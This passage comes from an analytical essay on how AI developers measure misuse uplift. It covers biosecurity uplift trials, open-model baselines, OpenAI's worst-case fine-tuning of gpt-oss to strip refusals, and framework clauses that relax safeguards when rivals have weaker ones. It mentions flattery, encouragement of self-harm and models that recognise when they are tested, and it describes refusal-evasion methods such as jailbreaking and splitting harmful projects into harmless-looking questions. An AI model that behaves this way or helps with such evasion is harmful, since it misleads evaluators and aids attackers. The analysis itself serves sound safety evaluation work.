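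This adjustment is probably still too small, because defensive AI would also stop crimes committed without AI. By the paper's figures, total harm with AI is $567.9 billion. Defences that reduced all of it by 12% would bring it back to the original $500 billion, so AI would have added no net harm. A baseline in which neither attackers nor defenders use AI has to be compared with a world in which both do, or the comparison overstates how much harm AI has added.

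This objection is weaker for a misuse threshold, which is meant to determine when a developer must keep a capability away from attackers. Defenders can often benefit without attackers having the same access. In the table above, restricting the model to vetted customers removes more than 99% of the added harm, though only under the assumption that vetting works very well. Society's net gain or loss matters more when a government judges AI as a whole. It also varies by field, since a software company can release a fix within hours, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer.

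### When every new model crosses

A fixed limit distinguishes between models only while some of them are below it. OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under version 2 of its framework, did not reach High in any category. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* described a new product that the company treated as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI later treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 the same way. If the 2021 baseline stays in place, there is little reason to expect a more capable successor to fall back below the threshold.

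The problem is more extreme in the harm estimates. Anterola and colleagues measure a model's cyber ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Under their assumptions, a model that failed every time would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing and other common crime. If the limit were $1 billion above a world without AI, the test result would not change the verdict on unrestricted release.

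One reply is that a fixed threshold should behave this way. Crossing OpenAI's High threshold requires the company to add safeguards before release but does not forbid release. If every new model can help a novice with a biological weapon, every new model needs those safeguards. A rule that stopped applying once the danger became common would be hard to defend. This reply is weaker for a threshold that forbids release, because a developer would have to withhold all its later models, including those that differ little from one another.

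Developers can also add higher thresholds while keeping the same baseline date, as OpenAI has with Critical, or they can state how large an effect they mean. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A number would distinguish between models whose effects all count as "meaningful". For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a set computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. Anterola and colleagues would keep this threshold even if the dollar estimates changed.

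Fixing the baseline date does not stop a company from changing the rest of the threshold's wording. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "many models already" provide significant help. It concluded that the literal wording did not match the risk it had in mind, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. That may be a fair correction of a badly drafted rule, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish from moving the limit because models had reached it.

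### What withholding one model achieves

A developer can't determine the effect of its own release from total uplift alone, even if that uplift is measured perfectly. In the invented example, a company that withholds its model prevents at most 8 of the 32 points, because people can already get the rest elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed standard could also handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and might be impossible to sustain without industry-wide rules.

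Some critics reject the idea that developers are excused if their models add little to existing risk. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* describes a virus laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It argues that other careless laboratories would not make that risk acceptable, and that a developer should likewise answer for the danger of its own model. This argument is about responsibility, and it is compatible with the claim that withholding the model may prevent very little harm.

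The effect of withholding a model also depends on how many developers apply the same rule. If every developer in the example used the no-AI baseline and its 25-point limit, the open model, at 24 points, could stay available, and none of them would release the new model without safeguards. Total uplift would then stay below 25 points, which no single company could achieve alone. But one developer could undo this by publishing the weights of a model that scores 62. The no-AI baseline would still measure total uplift correctly, at 32 points. From that figure, the next company with an equally strong model could tell that total uplift was over the limit, but not whether withholding its own model would make any difference.

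## Internet search as the baseline

Most uplift experiments approximate novices from 2021 by recruiting people today and keeping chatbots away from some of them. Researchers randomly assign participants to a control group, which has only the internet, or to a second group, which also has the model under test. Both groups attempt the same task in the same amount of time. If the task is to write a plan, experts score the plans, preferably without knowing which group wrote them. If it is laboratory work, the researchers check whether it succeeded. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in skill only by chance, and the difference tends to shrink as the groups grow.

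### Why search became the default

By 2023, testers had got language models to produce information relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a report on a trial of GPT-4, argues that this does not show uplift, because the same information may be just as easy to find online. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly argues for comparing a model with the "most easily accessible alternative", which the company takes to be the internet.

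Amazon names internet search as a comparison in its thresholds and gives it as an example in its definition of an uplift study. Other companies are vaguer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), company thresholds typically compare a model with "other available resources", which could include a chatbot.

Few companies have published uplift trials, which are expensive to run. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in January 2024.

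Amazon's first published test did not make the comparison that the company's own threshold calls for. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts scored the model's answers to 120 biology prompts. The model answered 78 of them directly, with an average accuracy of 8.7 out of 10. The test had no group that used only the internet, so these scores can't be used to measure how much the model adds to a search engine.

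Amazon commissioned an uplift study of a later model with nearly 800 participants. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report that the model stayed below the overall threshold but gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, and that Amazon added filters and monitoring in response. They do not give the groups' scores or the rules for the control group, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion or compare it with other trials.

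### The first trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers had seven weeks to plan a fictional biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of the models. Eight experts rated how feasible each plan was, biologically and operationally, on a scale from 1 to 9. The combined score averaged 3.52 for the internet-only teams and 3.30 for the teams with a model. No plan reached the study's satisfactory range.

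Twelve teams are too few to rule out a useful amount of help. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. The researchers added two teams with little experience of biology or language models. Both had access to a model, but they produced two of the three lowest scores. The researchers also added a team skilled at getting around a model's refusals. It scored 5.24, the highest score and, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, almost double the corresponding teams' average. But the team owed its success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Its score is not fully comparable with the others, because its plan skipped a joint review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

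OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered research questions on five stages of a biological attack, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

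These gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, though the company notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome tested. OpenAI also questions whether statistical significance is the right standard. The usual tests are designed to limit false alarms, but in safety testing a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

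Meta ran a similar comparison for its Llama 3 model in 2024 and also reported no significant uplift.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025 Anthropic found a much larger effect with Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which had "basic internet resources", averaged 25%. The group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, and a group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%.

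Anthropic divides the scores instead of subtracting them, which gives 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. But its ratio was close enough to 2.8 that Anthropic could not rule out significant help to people with basic technical training, and it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

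A small change in the control score could have altered this result. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. So 2.5 points of help from AI-written material online would have been enough to keep the model below the lower limit. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in groups of 8 to 10.

No model could have reached the upper limit. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio to a control score of 25% cannot exceed 4. Anthropic also gives the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain over 25% is 75 points.

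Anthropic says it measures success relative to the tools available in 2023, but the control group used the internet as it was during the trial, and the description of the trial does not mention AI summaries in search results. If participants could see such summaries, they had more help than the baseline allows, and the reported ratio is too low.

### Trials on computers and in laboratories

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reports large gains, on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with language models. That is about 3.4 times as high; the paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. The gain varied widely between tasks. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. On a set of long virology tasks, the internet-only group scored 0.582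 and the model group 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill and practiced judgment, so a good plan may not lead to a successful experiment. Early trials were too small to establish how much a model helps. Anthropic's 2024 trial of eight people found no uplift, and even the internet-only participants did surprisingly well on its fairly basic procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people using only the internet, but it was also too small for a statistically significant result.

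*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps of producing a virus. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

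The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, which rules out an uplift of 25 points on the whole sequence. The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the ratio of the two rates extends to 2.6.

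Models may have helped more with single steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

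| Trial | Internet only | Internet plus model | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4, planning | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4, planning | 25% | 42% | 17 | 1.7 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | About 5% | Over 17% | About 12 | About 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

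The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but the table shows that the control score strongly affects which limit a result exceeds. Opus 4's uplift of 38 points exceeds the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues proposed, but its ratio is below Anthropic's 2.8. On the computer-based tasks, the uplift of 12 points is below the 25-point limit, but the ratio is above 2.8 because the internet-only group scored so low that 12 points more than tripled accuracy.

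### How AI gets into the control group

AI can help a control group through summaries in search results, web pages written with chatbots, and participants' own use of chatbots. This help shrinks the measured uplift because it improves the control group's results but usually adds little for people who already have a powerful model.

AI summaries in search results are the easiest to exclude. They were still experimental when Mouton and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2023, so they probably made little difference to the RAND teams. The rules for those teams excluded the dark web, printed material and sources in other languages. OpenAI told its control group that using any generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them, and supervisors watched the biologists' screens. Hong and colleagues instead supplied the computers and blocked AI summaries and chatbot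 websites on both the devices and the network.

AI-written pages are harder to keep out. A firewall that blocks every known chatbot still lets through a laboratory guide written with a chatbot and posted on an ordinary website. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that researchers restrict which search engines or websites the control group can use, or limit the group to 2023-level online resources. Like any dated baseline, a 2023 limit also removes newer advances by human authors. It is unclear how much AI-written pages help a novice, but the problem will grow as they accumulate.

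People in the control group may also use chatbots at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the drug themselves, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. Home use matters more in a trial that lasts weeks than in OpenAI's, which was a single session of up to five hours. Hong and colleagues banned study outside the laboratory. Four of the 76 people in their control group later admitted to getting help from AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had received the full benefit of a model, the measured uplift would have shrunk by only about 5%. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it.

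A firewall can't remove what people learned from chatbots before a trial. About half of the students in OpenAI's study used language models every day. Random assignment spreads such people across both groups, so their knowledge tends to raise both scores. This could lower uplift, because they may have less left to learn from the model, or raise it, because experienced users may get more out of the model. OpenAI found no link between earlier use and accuracy, but it had too few participants to be sure. Hong and colleagues reduced differences in experience by training everyone to use language models for four hours before assigning the groups.

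Some restrictions instead make the control group weaker than a real attacker. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. These rules applied to both groups, but the model group could still ask a chatbot questions. An attacker who could ask a knowledgeable friend would probably gain less from a model than the trial suggests.

### What a low uplift can mean

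Low uplift is reassuring only if it comes from the model's lack of ability, but it can have other causes, such as refusals. In the RAND trial, one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The resulting score reflects the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge, so it is weak evidence of what the same model could do for someone who had removed them. In OpenAI's study, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% for the biologists, who had the unrestricted version. Because the two groups used different versions, the biologists' larger gain is not good evidence that GPT-4 helps experts more than students.

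A strong control group limits how much uplift a trial can show. In Anthropic's small laboratory trial, everyone did well, so a model had little room to improve the results. The implication depends on why the control group did well. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected. If participants succeed because human-written sources are good, the model adds little for people like them, but the trial understates what AI has added if they succeed because of an AI summary.

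This explanation doesn't fit the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where almost everyone in the control group failed. The trial had too few successes on those tasks to compare the groups. The researchers chose the sample size assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence. At the control group's observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

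Participants may also use a model badly. In the same trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and some people barely used the models. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so asking too little was not the only problem. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

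There was also direct evidence that the models were weak. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Researchers can separate these explanations with further comparisons. They can give the model the same task without a human user, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* does. If the model does well alone but novices using it do badly, the problem is how people use it, which may change as they gain experience even if the model stays the same. Researchers can also add a group of skilled users, as RAND did. For laboratory work, where a chatbot can't handle the equipment, comparing participants' progress through intermediate steps helps show where they get stuck.

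The result from Hong and colleagues is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence about stronger models or more practised users. The researchers warn against treating it as a worst case.

### Which attackers the search baseline fits

Anthropic's early definition of its third safety level, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reproduces, gives search engines as an example of "non-AI baselines". Ordinary search no longer qualifies because it now includes AI summaries. Blocking the summaries for the control group comes close to a non-AI baseline, but few people still search that way. A developer that reports uplift over "internet search" should therefore say whether the control group could see AI summaries. Filtered search is better for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can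 do. Unfiltered search is more realistic for measuring the effect of giving a chatbot to someone who would otherwise just search the web.

Neither version suits skilled attackers, for whom Raman and colleagues proposed a comparison with specialist textbooks. The mismatch is greater for governments. Anthropic's fourth safety level concerns help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, which can hire specialists with far more to draw on than basic internet access. The table of contents of Anthropic's later system card lists a virology uplift trial for that level.

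Internet search is the most natural baseline for novices working alone, but the reason for choosing it has weakened even for them. Anthropic chose the internet because it was the most accessible alternative. For someone who already uses a chatbot every day, as half of OpenAI's students did, the most accessible alternative to a new model is probably another chatbot. Search remains a realistic baseline for an attacker who avoids chatbots because providers refuse dangerous requests and monitor conversations. But an attacker who can run an open-weight model on a private computer avoids that monitoring.

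## The best openly available model as the baseline

The open-model baseline fits an attacker who already runs an open-weight model and gains from a new release only if it can do something the old one can't. Evaluators should compare the new model with the open model most capable at the harmful task, whatever its general ability, and should measure that open model without refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so an attacker can often download a version that no longer refuses.

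### What counts as already available

The open-model baseline is narrower than a baseline of everything available today, which also includes search engines, specialist software and the closed models that companies run on their own computers. In the broader baseline, a closed model counts only for as much help as attackers can get from it, which depends on its safeguards.

In the earlier invented example, novices' plans averaged 54 with the best open model and 62 with the new one. Suppose another company serves a closed model that would raise the average to 60 if it answered every question. While its refusals work, novices do better with the open model, so the baseline is 54 whether or not the evaluator includes closed models. If someone then publishes a reliable jailbreak, novices can average 60 with the closed model. The new model then adds only 2 points over the best available tool, but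 still adds 8 over the open-model baseline, which stays at 54.

If the rival company blocks the jailbreak or withdraws its model, the open model is again the best available tool. But a developer that published its weights in the meantime because they added only 2 points cannot reverse that release. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. After outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can make an open model harder to get by removing it, but people who have copies can keep using and sharing them.

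A closed rival is therefore a poor baseline for an open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with both existing tools and proprietary models, and considers the added risk minimal if a release only repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. A closed model's dangerous capabilities may not be that accessible. An open model that only matches a closed one offers the same capabilities permanently and without monitoring.

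### The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues

Open models were originally the subject of the marginal-risk comparison, not its baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The 25 authors wanted to settle a dispute about whether open models were dangerous enough to restrict. Their framework has six steps:

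1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk open models add, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

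Kapoor and colleagues' baseline in the second and third steps excludes open models, whereas a company that compares its new model with the best open one includes existing open models in its baseline. Both comparisons measure "marginal risk", but the results can differ widely. In the invented example, if closed models' safeguards hold, novices in a world without open models have only internet search and score 38. Releasing the new model openly would then add 24 points by Kapoor and colleagues' comparison and 8 by the company's.

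The framework allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. For example, an evaluator could compare releasing a model openly with offering it only through a restricted online service. For that comparison, Kapoor and colleagues want evidence about how well the service's safeguards work, because a closed release is not automatically safer.

The framework also considers defences, whereas an uplift trial measures only what attackers achieve. A model may write better phishing emails than a criminal could, but the added harm is limited if a filter catches both equally well. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that these six studies are not necessarily wrong, but are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

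They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open models made this much easier for non-experts, and many of the models could run on an ordinary laptop or phone. The judgment about vulnerabilities dates from February 2024, two years before any model completed the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as a test, so it is weak evidence about current models.

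Kapoor and colleagues do not present the framework as a complete method for deciding on releases. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Current wording at Meta, at Microsoft and in the EU

Companies have since applied the idea to their own models. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Existing tools can include open models, and Meta and Microsoft have each adopted wording that covers them.

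Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, set thresholds by "the extent to which frontier AI would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If an attacker could carry out the scenario with another developer's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied this test.

The test has an odd consequence when two models are equally dangerous, because neither is unique. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

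Meta has largely abandoned the test. In the version of 7 April 2026, renamed Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold if its deployment "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome". Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome, and two equally capable models could both meet that definition. The old wording remains in part of the Critical threshold, which a model also reaches if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta used to stop development at Critical and withhold release at High, but under the new version it can proceed at either level if it has validated enough safeguards.

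Meta's baseline is still hard to determine. The framework covers only outcomes that nobody can currently achieve "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI", which is a no-AI baseline. Its cyber scenarios require a large saving in cost or time over what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Meta's glossary defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing, so this second baseline, though it sounds the same, literally leaves rival models available to the attacker. In the glossary, the control group in an uplift study has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If those include the best open model, a study could find little uplift from a model that would show large uplift over a control group using search alone.

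Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as revised in February 2026, Microsoft assesses risk partly by a model's uplift "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". The word "currently" means that the baseline changes as new tools and open models are released. Microsoft does not say how much weight this comparison gets, but the result can affect whether a model is rated low, medium, high or critical before safeguards are applied. A strong open model could therefore help keep a new model out of the high category, where Microsoft requires further review and stronger protection.

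The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate commitments for safety measures (Commitment 5) and security measures (Commitment 6). Williams and colleagues conclude that a company can apparently judge its security risks relative to open models under Commitment 6, but find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because a thief gains little by stealing a company's weights if anyone can download an equally capable model. Refusals and monitoring, however, restrict people who use the company's own service and may never have considered running an open model.

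### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI relied on a comparison with open models when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied what a determined attacker could do with the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They further trained copies of it to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Testing only the released version would have missed the danger, because it refused harmful requests that a modified copy would answer.

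OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

To judge whether the tuned model reached the High threshold, the researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. If the tuned model was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High. o3 served only to mark a level known to be below the threshold, so it did not matter whether attackers could use it. Since OpenAI defines High for biology relative to the tools of 2021, this part of the study indirectly used a fixed baseline.

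To answer the question about open models, the researchers needed an open-model baseline, so they tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They estimated what web browsing would add by using Perplexity Deep Research, a research tool that appears to be based on a DeepSeek model. They ran four biology tests of their own, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more.

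| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
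| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

These comparisons with open models favored the tuned model because the researchers had not tuned the other models or given them the same tools. When they compared gpt-oss as released, without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

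In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the results don't show whether it was ahead of other open models there. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated network attacks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They describe its marginal risk over existing open models as minimal, though they accept that it may add a small amount of new biological capability.

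The evidence on the High threshold is stronger than the evidence on marginal risk. The tuned gpt-oss model scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and on cybersecurity, although the two were roughly level on SecureBio's tests. The comparison with other open models is less consistent, because gpt-oss was clearly better at troubleshooting. If most attacks fail at troubleshooting, that lead may matter more than equal performance elsewhere.

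Finding "no clear difference" also doesn't show that the models are equal. Some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide, so a real lead could go unnoticed, and a noisier test makes that more likely. A developer that wants to show that its model adds little should therefore check the largest lead consistent with the results. Raman and colleagues' margin of safety favours the upper end of an uplift estimate for the same reason.

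Finally, the study compared models with each other and did not measure what a person achieves with each one. Hong and colleagues found in a laboratory trial that novices can get far less from a model than its test scores suggest.

### Whether one model can substitute for another

OpenAI argues that the marginal risk of gpt-oss is small because attackers who could not get it would use another open model and do about as well. This argument depends on five premises.

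1. Anyone can already download a model at least as capable at the harmful task.
2. Attackers know about that model.
3. They can switch to it at little cost.
4. Using both models together is no better than using one.
5. Evaluators tested both models equally hard.

Williams and colleagues include a table of conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same if a company lowered its safeguards because a rival's were weaker. The conditions apply equally to a new release. Among them are the premises that misusers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and would gain no advantage from using both. Williams and colleagues rate the first two as questionable and doubt the third.

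An average score is not enough to establish that the existing model is as capable as the new one. It has to be at least as good at each step that matters, or the new model can remove a bottleneck. It also has to be as usable. Kapoor and colleagues point out that expertise and the cost of computing power can keep people from using an open model even when its weights are public. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only test scores, and that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or modify and how often they hallucinate. A new model that matches the best open one but runs on much cheaper hardware could reach attackers who could not afford to run the open one.

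Attackers may not realise that an existing model could help them, because its dangerous capabilities may not be public knowledge. They may instead choose the best-known model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt an attack, and that each has a 1% chance of success with internet search and a 3% chance with a capable open model. If only 200 of them know about the existing open model and use it, the expected number of successes is 14. If a famous company then releases an equally capable model, and 800 people use one or the other, the expected number rises to 26.

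The 12 extra successes come from the 600 people who used to rely on search. Search is the right baseline for them, and a comparison between two models leaves out their gain. It is safer to assume that skilled attackers know about the best tool, because they have more reason and ability to look for it.

Switching from one open model to another is usually easy, particularly when an online platform hosts both. Switching from a closed service to an open model can be harder, as Williams and colleagues note, because the user may have to find computing power and set up the software. The premise is therefore more plausible for a new open release than for a closed chatbot. People who already use a company's chatbot don't have to switch if the company weakens its safeguards.

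Two models with equal average scores may be good at different things, so an attacker may gain by using both. Suppose an attack has two independent steps. One model gives an attacker an 80% chance of success at planning and 20% at laboratory work, and the other gives 20% and 80%. With either model alone, the chance of completing both steps is 16%. An attacker who uses each model for the step it is better at has a 64% chance. A comparison of averages would show no uplift from adding the second model.

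Attackers can also combine an open model with a closed one by dividing a harmful project into questions that look harmless on their own. Wallace and colleagues mention this as one way around o3's refusals, and Meta says it may explore how risks arise when models are used together. Adding a second model helps least when the existing model is at least as good at every step, though the second could still help an attacker catch the first one's mistakes.

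Unequal testing is not always a reason to reject a result, because overstating the marginal risk is safer than understating it. Suppose the new model would score 60 with tuning and the existing one 58, and each would score 50 without it. If evaluators tune only the new model, it appears to add 10 points when it really adds 2, which overstates the marginal risk. If they tune only the existing model, the new one appears to be 8 points behind when it is really 2 ahead. Wallace and colleagues made the safer error. They say they could not tune every comparison model, and they expect most of the differences in testing to have favoured gpt-oss, the new model.

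Even equal testing measures the models only as they are on the day of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that this comparison does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can later modify an open model. Users may improve the older open model too, so later changes don't necessarily widen the gap, but if they do, the developer can't withdraw the new model. The framework also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make the results unreliable.

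### When the argument succeeds

Different premises tend to fail for different attackers. Novices are more likely to be unaware of an open model or unable to run it. Skilled attackers can find and run one, but they are also better at combining models. A developer should therefore test the argument separately for each kind of attacker, starting with threat identification, as Kapoor and colleagues do.

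The argument is most convincing for decisions about how well to protect a closed model's weights from theft. Someone capable of stealing them would almost certainly know about open models and be able to run them. If an open model is at least as good at every relevant step, stealing the closed one would add very little to what the thief could already do. This supports the special treatment of security in the EU code. The argument also works for a minor new open release that is no better at any step, no easier to run and no better known than a model already in wide use.

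The case for this baseline is much weaker when the new model is a famous company's first strong open model, or when it leads at a step where attackers usually fail. The gpt-oss study supports the premise about capability on most of its biology tests, and its unequal testing errs on the side of caution. It did not test awareness, switching or the combined use of open models. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was not far more capable in biology than existing open models, but weaker evidence that the release added almost no risk.

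OpenAI did not have to rely on that evidence alone, because it had also concluded that the tuned model was below High. Wallace and colleagues want developers of open models to keep checking the absolute level of risk, since a series of small advances could otherwise carry open models past the threshold. They also think that even small open models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer whose open model reached High would have to justify its release by the comparison with other open models alone.

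## Company clauses that relax safeguards when rivals have weaker ones

A framework can measure uplift from a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and still let rival models affect which safeguards that model needs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the clearest case. A footnote in version 3.1 sets the baseline for its misuse thresholds as a world without generative AI, so no rival's release can bring a model back under a threshold. But when the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same level with less effective safeguards. If one has, Google DeepMind considers its own release less likely to raise risk materially.

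In the earlier invented example, the new model scores 62, which is 32 points above a world without AI and over the 25-point limit regardless of what rivals do. Suppose the company must add safeguards that keep novices' plans below 55. A rival then sells an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak, so novices can already reach 62. The company can argue that its safeguards now prevent almost nothing and that it may weaken them. Its model is still over the threshold, but crossing the threshold no longer requires the same protection, a change that anyone who checked only the threshold's wording would miss.

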